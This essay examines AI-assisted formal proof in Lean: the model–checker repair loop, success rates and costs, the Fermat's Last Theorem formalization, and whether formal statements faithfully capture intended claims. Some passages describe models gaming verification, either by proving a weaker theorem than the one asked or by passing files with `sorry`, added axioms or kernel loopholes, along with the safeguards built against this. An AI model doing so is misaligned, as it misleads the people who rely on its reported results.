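Friedman raises a related worry when he says that trusting Lean is "basically an appeal to authority." His essay in Proofs and Prompts argues that because mathematical objects are abstract, mathematicians can doubt a claim as severely as Descartes did and still resolve the doubt for themselves. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points will soon be convinced that it can meet the circle in at most two. He thinks this experience is lost when a reader relies on a certificate instead.

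He is right about the experience, but a reader's conviction can be mistaken, as it often is when a flawed proof gets past a referee. The checker's authority is also unusually easy to test, since other people can repeat the check or run a second checker. Checking the largest proofs takes more than a laptop. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He finished on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent him. Still, DeMillo and Lipton themselves insist that no proof should gain authority "on the basis of provenance alone", and a program that applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, meets that demand well.

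### What else a proof should provide

DeMillo and Lipton argue that even if the statement is right and the checker perfect, an unreadable proof has little use because it conveys only a single bit, verified or not verified. A readable proof contains methods that other mathematicians can adapt to different problems. If a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, DeMillo and Lipton put its utility at "effectively zero".

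Simply knowing that a proof is correct can be very useful. Many papers prove that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then something else follows. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such work remains valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. They are right about the implication, but its conclusion is not established until somebody proves the hypothesis. People could then use the conclusion without understanding that proof. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. For that purpose, he mostly needs to know that proofs are correct.

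DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company claiming an important theorem should submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. This test would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands the proof, but it would not reliably show whether every step is valid. An audience could hardly have caught October's sign error from a talk. DeMillo and Lipton themselves say that acceptance for such a meeting does not certify that a proof is correct.

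In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) make the more general claim that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it suits the purposes proofs serve in mathematical practice.

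A correct proof can still be of little value if it establishes something trivial, or something about structures that have no bearing on the rest of mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson locate much of the value in the work around the proof, such as finding good definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he counts as his second-best result. Its proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it.

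Even faulty proofs and failed attempts can be useful, because they can lead to new mathematics. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that his results on trade-offs between computing time and memory came from a failed attempt to prove something else.

Both halves of the claim seem right, but neither is a reason to skip the check. Someone relying on a theorem needs to know it is true, and a wrong proof doesn't show that, even if it inspires a new field. The claim is a reason not to treat a long list of verified theorems as progress in itself.

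Weatherall and Wolfson also recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav about an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because new methods and concepts come from the search for proofs. Unlike the oracle, a model paired with a checker leaves behind a complete proof that people can work on.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests treating an unreadable proof like badly written software. A program could turn repeated passages into lemmas and replace others with citations of a shared library. The proof would get shorter and use concepts that readers already know. A proof checker can test each new version, so the editing can't introduce an invalid step unnoticed. A shorter proof is not always more enlightening, though, and Letovsky allows that comprehensibility and insight may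 be different.

Formalization has sometimes improved an argument for human readers. According to a comment on Fortnow's post, a recent proof by Terence Tao and others relied on a heavyweight theorem that was not in Lean's library, and a contributor found a simpler argument to replace it during the formalization. Models can also improve the prose. According to a comment relayed by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, most of OpenAI's October papers are hard to read even for experts, but Claude wrote a clearer version of one on request. Someone needs to read such a rewrite carefully, since the proof checker has not been run on it.

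In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026), AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version, which covers nearly all of the paper's own argument. The human author chose the questions, read and edited the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main formal definitions and statements. Because Lean checked the details, the author could read for meaning without also having to catch every wrong sign.

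Formal proof checking needs people who can tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, wants AI systems to put their most consequential claims in machine-checkable form. He also calls the trained ability to verify, interpret and challenge mathematical reasoning a form of infrastructure that institutions take generations to build. Mathematicians acquire this ability partly by reading proofs. If they read far fewer because a program has already checked them, fewer people will be able to spot a wrong definition, and more false claims will be accepted as proved.

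## Pairing a language model with a proof checker

Human readers and language models used as judges both miss errors, but a proof checker needs a formal proof to check. Writing one for a major theorem used to take years. Language models can now do most of the writing. Their drafts often fail the check, but the checker's error messages show where the proof failed, and the model can use them to try again.

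### The loop

Most systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Fix the formal statement, so that the model can't change it later.
2. Have the model draft a plan in ordinary prose.
3. Break the plan into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that the main proof will use.
4. Have the model write a formal proof of each lemma, and a proof of the theorem from the lemmas.
5. Run the proof checker.
6. If the checker rejects anything, return its error messages to the model, which repairs the proof or changes the plan. Then run the checker again.
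7. Stop when the checker accepts the whole proof, or when the budget of time, money or attempts runs out.

A model that can't prove a theorem may prove an easier one instead. To prevent this, *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a system that runs on Claude Opus 4.7 by default, stores the original statement as an "anchor". It counts a theorem as solved only if the final version still has that statement, every lemma in the plan has a proof, and the file contains no `sorry` and no new axiom.

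Lemmas need less protection. The model can freely reword or drop them, because a badly chosen lemma wastes effort but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Lean's messages in step 6 give the line where a proof failed and the goal at that point, which is the statement still to be proved. GPT-5.4 did better on *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems, when it could read these messages and search the library. Many of its failures could therefore be repaired, though this used extra tokens.

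### One lemma, two attempts

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a full record of the loop working on a small lemma about rings. A ring is a system where one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the whole numbers or square matrices (square tables of numbers). With matrices, a × b and b × a can differ. The lemma is that if swapping two elements changes the sign of their product, so that ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b².

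The model found the right argument at once. Multiplying out the square gives a² + ab + ba + b², and the two middle terms cancel. Its first formal proof followed this plan. It stated a helper fact, ab + ba = 0, and used the Lean tactic `ring` to prove it. A related tactic, `ring_nf`, was supposed to multiply out the square so that the proof could replace ab + ba with 0.

Lean rejected the attempt with three errors. In the first, `ring` had made no progress on the helper fact. In the other two, one for each square, Lean could not find ab + ba in the goal. The messages also printed the goal, which still read (a + b)² = a² + b² because no step had multiplied out the square.

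The model worked out why. These tactics are built for rings where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and the lemma was about rings in general. It wrote itself a short note saying so, adding that the helper fact was true and worth keeping. In the second attempt it planned to expand the square by hand, using Mathlib's basic rules for multiplying out brackets:

```
(a + b)²  =  (a + b)(a + b)
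          =  a(a + b) + b(a + b)
          =  aa + ab + ba + bb
          =  a² + 0 + b²
```

This attempt completed the proof. The only earlier error was the choice of tactic. The mathematics had been right from the start, and a human reader would probably have accepted the first version.

Models are better at fixing local errors than at fixing a bad plan. *MathAdv* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models received up to three rounds of Lean's error messages. The feedback mostly helped them fix syntax errors and other local slips. The remaining failures were often unfinished goals or misapplied theorems, and feedback did not reliably repair a wrong strategy. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could also search the library and inspect files, solved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed without these tools.

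### Why a low success rate can be enough

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a valid proof, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 2% and k = 200, this is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A model that fails in 98% of its attempts at a proof can still find one 98% of the time if it makes enough attempts. The failures use up only time and money, and nobody has to read them, because a sound checker rejects them all, whereas a model judge would eventually accept one.

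The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which can be badly misleading when p is an average. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt of proving each theorem in one half of a set, and no chance of proving the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 200 attempts at each theorem will prove only half of them.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Requena and colleagues tested four models on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a formal version of problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. Without feedback, 20 independent attempts per problem proved only about 5% of them, and more attempts hardly helped on the hardest problems. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) points out that a single model also tends to fail in the same way repeatedly, so its system takes drafts from two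 models, a general one and one trained on Lean proofs.

Repairing a failed proof works better than starting over because each attempt builds on the last. On LeanCat, a set of theorems in the abstract field of category theory, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 8% of the theorems with one attempt at each and 12% with four. It proved 59% in the loop that Requena and colleagues built. A single run of the loop could include up to 50 rounds, so part of the gain came from trying more often, but going from one independent attempt to four had added less than four percentage points.

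Letting the model keep its own notes also helped, leading to 7% more proofs on average at a 20% lower cost than showing it its last five attempts. But a model can also rely on a note that is wrong. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 report from the formal methods company Galois, describes using Claude to formalize a computer science paper. In rare cases, Claude misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error message, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. These mistakes took so long to undo that the author thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

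### Whole proofs, single steps and sketches

Systems differ in how much the model writes before the checker runs. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps, Lean checks each one, and the system continues from the most promising results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, works this way. An invalid step fails immediately, so the system never builds on it. But the number of branches grows quickly, and the system has to estimate which unfinished proofs are worth continuing.

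The model can instead write the whole proof, have it checked, and repair it. A draft may contain a dozen errors, but the model can follow a plan throughout and reorganize the argument if the plan fails. Requena and colleagues found that such systems dominated the PutnamBench rankings by January 2026. One likely reason is that general-purpose models had become much better at writing Lean, so more of their drafts were close enough to repair.

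In a third design, the model writes only an outline. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, an influential early example by Albert Jiang and others, started from an informal proof. A language model turned it into a formal outline with gaps, and an older kind of automatic prover tried to fill them. This suited the models of the time, which could often produce the main idea of a proof but were poor at formal detail.

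*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) develops the same idea. Its model writes a sketch and labels every step, for example as "induction" or "split" (proof by cases). A small kernel turns each step into exact claims that need proof. A sketch of the proof that n² + n is even, for instance, might split on whether n is even. The kernel would then require one proof that assumes n is even and another that assumes it isn't.

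The kernel proves the easy claims itself and sends others to outside solvers, which must return a certificate that a trusted program can check. If a claim fails, the kernel reports the step it came from and the kind of problem, such as a missing lemma. The model edits only that step, and the system keeps its results for the other steps. The system stops after a fixed number of repairs.

ProofSketcher solved 92% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly olympiad-style problems, against 89% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write Lean proofs. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the sketches contributed. The design also has a weak point in the code that translates claims for the outside solvers. If that code changes a claim's meaning, the solver may give a valid proof of a different claim.

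Outlines also let many agents, models that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, divide the work on a proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where a proof can cite theorems that nobody has proved yet. Its example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture implies that if you pick more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them is adjacent to √n or more of the others. One agent proved this from a few lemmas. Each lemma then became a separate task, and the theorem would count as proved once all the lemmas were.

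This only works if the statements never change, so the platform doesn't let anyone edit them. Agents can also submit a disproof, which is a formal proof that a statement is false. In the sensitivity project, one agent relied on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### Verdicts as a training signal

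Developers can also train a better generator on the checker's verdicts instead of a judge's scores. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so as long as it checks the right statement, the model can't earn a reward with a flawed proof.

Developers have to set up the test carefully. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, point out that a Lean file can compile even if it contains `sorry`, adds an axiom or proves a weaker theorem than the one requested. If the test accepted such files, training would teach the model to produce them. AXLE, a cloud service run by the company Axiom Math, rejects all three kinds.

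The proof checker also has to be fast, because training stops while it checks thousands of proofs. AXLE usually takes less than a second. Comparator, a stricter tool that rechecks every part of the proof from the beginning, took 99 times as long at the median. AXLE saves that time by assuming that everything in the file has already passed through Lean's kernel, although specially written code can get around the kernel. Xin and colleagues consider this rare in AI-generated proofs. But training would reward a model for finding this kind of loophole, so it seems wise to recheck at least a sample of the accepted proofs with Comparator.

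A model also learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a batch of 5,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of containing a valid proof. Developers have tried to solve this by having a second model invent theorems that are just within the first model's reach, or by splitting hard theorems into parts and training on the parts that the model can prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the second method but proved only 47 of the 672 problems (7%) in PutnamBench, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, proved 55% of the PutnamBench problems with one run of the repair loop per problem.

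*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) combines the two uses of the checker. It first uses the checker's verdicts to train a model, then uses them as feedback while the model splits a problem into pieces, repairs the pieces and puts them back together.

### What a formal proof costs

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

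Autoformalization, in which AI translates informal mathematics into a formal language, became practical in 2026. The table compares some projects from that year with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

| Project | Lines | Reported time and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by hand | 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 7 days, 30,000 agents, about $100,000 |
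| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 13 days, 6 agents, about $400 |
| A paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 16 days, 9 agents, about $600 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days, dozens of agents, about 6 billion output tokens |

Most of the apparent 250-fold drop in cost between the two textbooks may not be real. The $100,000 is the estimated cost of the model's output at metered prices, while the $400 is the price of two monthly subscriptions, which may be far below the cost of the computing. The second project also used newer models. Chen and colleagues, whose platform hosted it, say the two figures are not comparable.

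OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, released in September 2026, gives another striking comparison. The paper is 166 pages long, and OpenAI formalized it in about 17 hours, although people disagree about what the formal version shows. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, takes the old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page is 20 times harder. By hand, the job would then have taken

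166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

Cook concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the calculation is better evidence about speed than about cost, because it compares hours of human work with elapsed hours for a system that may have had a great deal of computing power.

The largest project so far is the formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we can learn a great deal about formalization from Claude's success, but nothing about mathematics. The argument was already known, and the model had to fill in the details.

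Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes early attempts to formalize the proof that failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run, in August 2026, used the Prove2Me platform and a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Prove2Me kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so agents could see what still needed a proof. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

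Agents also checked whether lemmas were true before any agent tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of the lemma, but other agents could have wasted hours looking for one.

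After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to rule out circular reasoning, because the platform checks each proof separately and assumes that the lemmas cited in it are true. If lemmas A and B relied on each other, both proofs could pass although neither lemma had been established. The team confirmed that there were no such circles and rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine about as powerful as the one Anthropic lent Buzzard.

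Anthropic reports an output of six billion tokens, about 460 for every line of the finished proof, but no dollar cost. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have gone into planning, reviewing and failed drafts. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, not counting the text the model had to read. The Kepler proof took twenty work-years, which would cost $2 million at an illustrative $100,000 each. So even the largest formal proof ever written may have cost less than the Kepler proof, and individuals can afford smaller ones. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days using three personal subscriptions.

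### What remains hard

Some theorems are hard to state formally because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that modern research uses, so somebody has to write them first. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The loop between model and checker helps much less with definitions than with proofs, because a wrong definition often causes no error, or causes one only much later, when a lemma that should be true turns out to be impossible to prove.

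The proofs are often much longer than necessary. Hales mentions that an AI-generated proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. In the Fermat proof, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This repetition arose partly because each proof was self-contained. That design made the project possible by letting agents work in parallel, but it also meant that they often proved the same small facts again.

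Duplication makes a proof harder to maintain and reuse, though no less valid. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and moving the Fermat proof to a newer version meant repairing 5,672 of its files individually. Many of the proof's intermediate theorems also cover only the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs, so a mathematician who wants a general version still has to prove it.

Finally, the loop can reach its limit without settling anything. Cook asked Claude for a formal proof of a theorem about splitting fractions into simpler ones, and pasted in Lean's error messages after each failure. After 11 rounds the file compiled, but it had five gaps marked with `sorry`. At least one can never be filled, because it is in the proof of a false lemma. According to the lemma, for any prime p, every number a can be written as a′ + q × pⁿ, where a′ has no factor in common with p. But if p = 2, a = 4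 and n = 1, then a′ = 4 − 2q, which is always even. Lean gives the same warning for a `sorry` whether the missing proof is easy or impossible.

One remedy is to also look for a disproof. AXLE has a tool for this, and a disproof on Prove2Me settles a question as firmly as a proof does. If both searches fail, the claim remains open, though the failure may still be informative. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system built by Requena and colleagues proved 98% of the theorems in one set of algebra problems and 24% in a much harder set. Suppose it had the same success rates on new statements, 90% of which were true. If it failed to prove one of the easier statements, the chance that the statement was true would fall from 90% to about 15%, and the statement should be checked for a mistake. If it failed to prove one of the harder statements, the chance would still be about 87%.

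## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker tests only the formal version of a claim, so the case for checking depends on its fourth premise, that people can state the claims that matter faithfully in the checker's language. In mathematics they usually can, but confirming that a formal statement is faithful may mean reading one line or several thousand, and a mistake often produces no error message.

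### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Whether the Lean statement matches the informal one is the first of four questions that Kevin Buzzard would ask about any Lean proof, before even trying to compile the code. His example on Xena is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The second line resembles Fermat's theorem, which is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the line reduces to 0 + 0 ≠ 0, so the statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

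Lean compiles this definition even though the statement is false, because compiling doesn't check whether a statement is true. Lean would reject any proof of it, so nobody could get a certificate for this version of the theorem. A misstatement that is false therefore mostly wastes the time of whoever tries to prove it.

This false version of Fermat's theorem does more harm as an assumption. Mathematicians often prove that one claim follows from another, and many papers start by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Everything follows from a false premise, so a formal proof that assumed this version of Fermat's theorem could reach any conclusion, and the checker would correctly accept the implication.

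### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

A misstatement is more dangerous if it is true, because then a proof exists and a model may find it. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give an example. The informal claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version says that for any natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. Lean also accepts a proof of this one:

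```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

This theorem assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true, meaning there is no case in which its conclusion could fail. The same assumptions would also prove that p is a million. The theorem's name suggests that it isn't vacuous, but the name has no effect on what Lean checks.

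Nobody would write "p = 4" here by accident, but a research theorem may have a dozen assumptions about complicated objects, and a conflict between two of them can be hard to notice.

Definitions can cause similar trouble. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib supplies default values where mathematicians would say there is no answer. Dividing a number by zero gives 0, and the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is also 0.

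Bastounis and colleagues show how the second default can hide a mistake. Let N be the least natural number n for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Defining r as 1/(N + 1) therefore does not define a number, and any sentence about r is meaningless. In Lean, however, N is 0 and r is 1, so the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 passes the check.

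### When the code covers less than the paper

A formal statement can also be sensible without being the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Buzzard reports on Xena that about 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete and included whatever it had.

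One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the whole conjecture. Buzzard calls even this an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think Lean had confirmed all of it.

Buzzard also says that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, more than Quanta Magazine's figure of about a third. The difference may depend on whether one counts papers or results, and on how one counts partial formalizations.

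OpenAI's release of early December shows that partial coverage can be enough for the main question. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the release's six papers concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them point for point. They are the same in the smooth sense if such a map is also smooth in both directions. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere in the smooth sense. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere.

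The Lean theorem states that the conjecture is false, and one exotic sphere is enough to prove that. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but OpenAI's release note says that the formal proof does not cover this claim. So the conjecture is settled, but anyone who wants to use the infinite family still has to rely on the written argument.

### How much there is to read

Miranda argues that a person only has to check the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the ideal case for this argument because its statement needs only the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already has.

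Other statements depend on much more code. The proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which makes it longer than many complete formal proofs. To know what it means, a person has to read those lines or trust whoever wrote them.

Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists every one of them, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library.

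According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of this library. A reader needs to check only the roughly 5,600 lines containing the definitions that matter, but these would fill more than 100 printed pages. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

In his view, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. However, if a definition were so loose that it covered the right group and many others, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than the one people wanted. The proof is therefore good evidence that the list is complete, but not that everything on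 it belongs there.

### The theorem and the written argument

Even if a formal statement is faithful, the proof in the accompanying paper may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use "autoformalization" for two tasks. One is to find a formal proof of a given statement, using the written proof as a guide. The other is to translate an entire text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing its meaning. The first task is easier, and it allows a model to change the argument to any extent.

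Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and asked it to write their argument as a Lean proof. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and said that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims fail at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1, the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This proved the theorem, which is true, but the written proof was still wrong.

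The written and formal versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differ too, though nobody has shown that the written one is wrong. One lemma concerns an equation in which F is a known function and the task is to solve for another function. It limits how large the solution and its first m derivatives can be, given the size of F and its derivatives:

- In the paper, it is enough to know the first m + 4 derivatives of F.
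- In the closest Lean theorem, one needs the first m + 5.

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F. The two proofs sum slightly different infinite series, and the Lean proof needs one extra derivative. Related estimates in the Lean code also need five extra derivatives, which was evidently enough to prove the final theorem.

A second difference is harder to assess. The paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure using a single measure of the velocity. The Lean proof uses a different argument, and its bound also depends on how sharply the velocity varies. But the Lean bound holds at every moment, while the paper's may fail on a negligible set of times, such as isolated moments.

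Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. But they also accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. Someone who only wants to use the theorem can rely on the formal proof, provided that its statement is faithful. The formal proof doesn't support citing the lemma with four extra derivatives, because Lean has checked only the version with five.

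Whether the statement is faithful depends on which claim a reader has in mind. The repository for the formal proof, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists two theorems. Under each, there is some smooth starting state and some smooth outside force for which the equations have no smooth solution that lasts forever. One theorem is about fluid filling all of space and rules out only solutions whose energy stays bounded. The other is about fluid moving in a repeating pattern. These match two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, labeled C and D. A reader who takes "blow-up" to mean that a smooth solution breaks down with no outside force would expect a stronger theorem, and would see the difference by reading the formal statement.

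### Whether a program could guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal statements. Such a program would remove the need to read the formal statement. Their proof builds on the earlier example of N, the least n for which an equation has no solution. A translator must determine whether N exists before it can handle a sentence about N.

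This was easy to see for x + y − n, but no fixed method can decide it for polynomials in general. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can always tell whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which answered Hilbert's tenth problem. Finding out whether N exists is even harder. If we had a device that could always tell whether a single equation has a solution, we could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually reach any equation that had none. But if every equation had a solution, we would test forever and never learn that N doesn't exist. The theorem shows that no other way of using the device would solve this once the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n.

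The result is correct, but its practical importance is limited. It applies only to a translator that must handle every possible text and always either translate it faithfully or correctly refuse. It does not apply to a translator that can also answer "I don't know". In ordinary mathematics, an author who defines the least number with some property is supposed to show that such a number exists, and a careful translator can require a formal proof of this before using the number. Human translators have no general method for these problems either, yet they formalize theorems. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every text, but leaves open how often a good translator makes mistakes.

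The evidence on whether formal statements say what was meant is less reassuring. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 declarations that passed the checker. Bastounis and colleagues quote people who examined the results. For one book, Meta had reported success on 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on all the others.

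Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. Two books are too few to establish an error rate for all 26, and people are more likely to post about bad translations than good ones. Models have also improved a great deal since the spring. Still, all of those 45,000 declarations had passed the checker, and readers could learn very little from that about whether the translations were good.

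### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The argument about OpenAI's August result on Connes's rigidity conjecture shows how hard it can be to settle a question about meaning. A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group with countably many elements. Different groups often produce the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group has two properties, known as ICC and property (T).

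A counterexample therefore needs two different groups with the same algebra, each having both properties. If a Lean file defined property (T) too loosely, it could contain a valid proof about groups that the conjecture doesn't cover.

In September theHigherGeometer posted the abstract of a paper that called OpenAI's disproof invalid. According to the abstract, the critic traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent ways it fails. The critic formalized both objections in Lean, with no errors and no use of `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

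Both sides had Lean proofs. If Lean's kernel is sound and the axioms are consistent, two accepted proofs can't contradict each other, so at least one side must have been wrong about what its formal theorem meant. Running the checker again could not show which side was wrong.

In August, *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) answered the larger question with a different counterexample, found mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools. A preliminary manuscript existed by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou checked only selected parts in Lean and reviewed the rest personally, and another mathematician read the manuscript carefully.

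Zhou also describes OpenAI's construction, in which each group in the basic pair has a commutative part, where the order of operations doesn't matter, and a second group that acts on it. The algebra depends on only some features of the commutative part, so two different versions of that part can give the same algebra. The groups are still different, because one contains an element that returns to its starting point after exactly four repetitions and the other has no such element. Contrary to the critic, Zhou states that OpenAI's groups have both required properties.

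*Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a third counterexample. It builds both groups from four-by-four matrices of whole numbers and proves the two properties directly. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI's construction.

The conjecture is therefore false, and the critic was wrong to call it open. A separate counterexample shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't quite settle whether OpenAI's Lean file is faithful, because a badly written formal statement could still mean something else. Zhou's account is about the groups, not the 223 lines of Lean that state the theorem, so a specialist would still have to compare the two.

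### Ways to test a formal statement

The most direct test is to have a person read the statement and every definition it depends on. Buzzard writes on Xena that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the problem with the false Fermat theorem. Experts have already reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, which saves a lot of this work. But at two minutes a line, the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups would take about 187 hours to read, or nearly five working weeks, and the reader would need to know both Lean and the sporadic groups.

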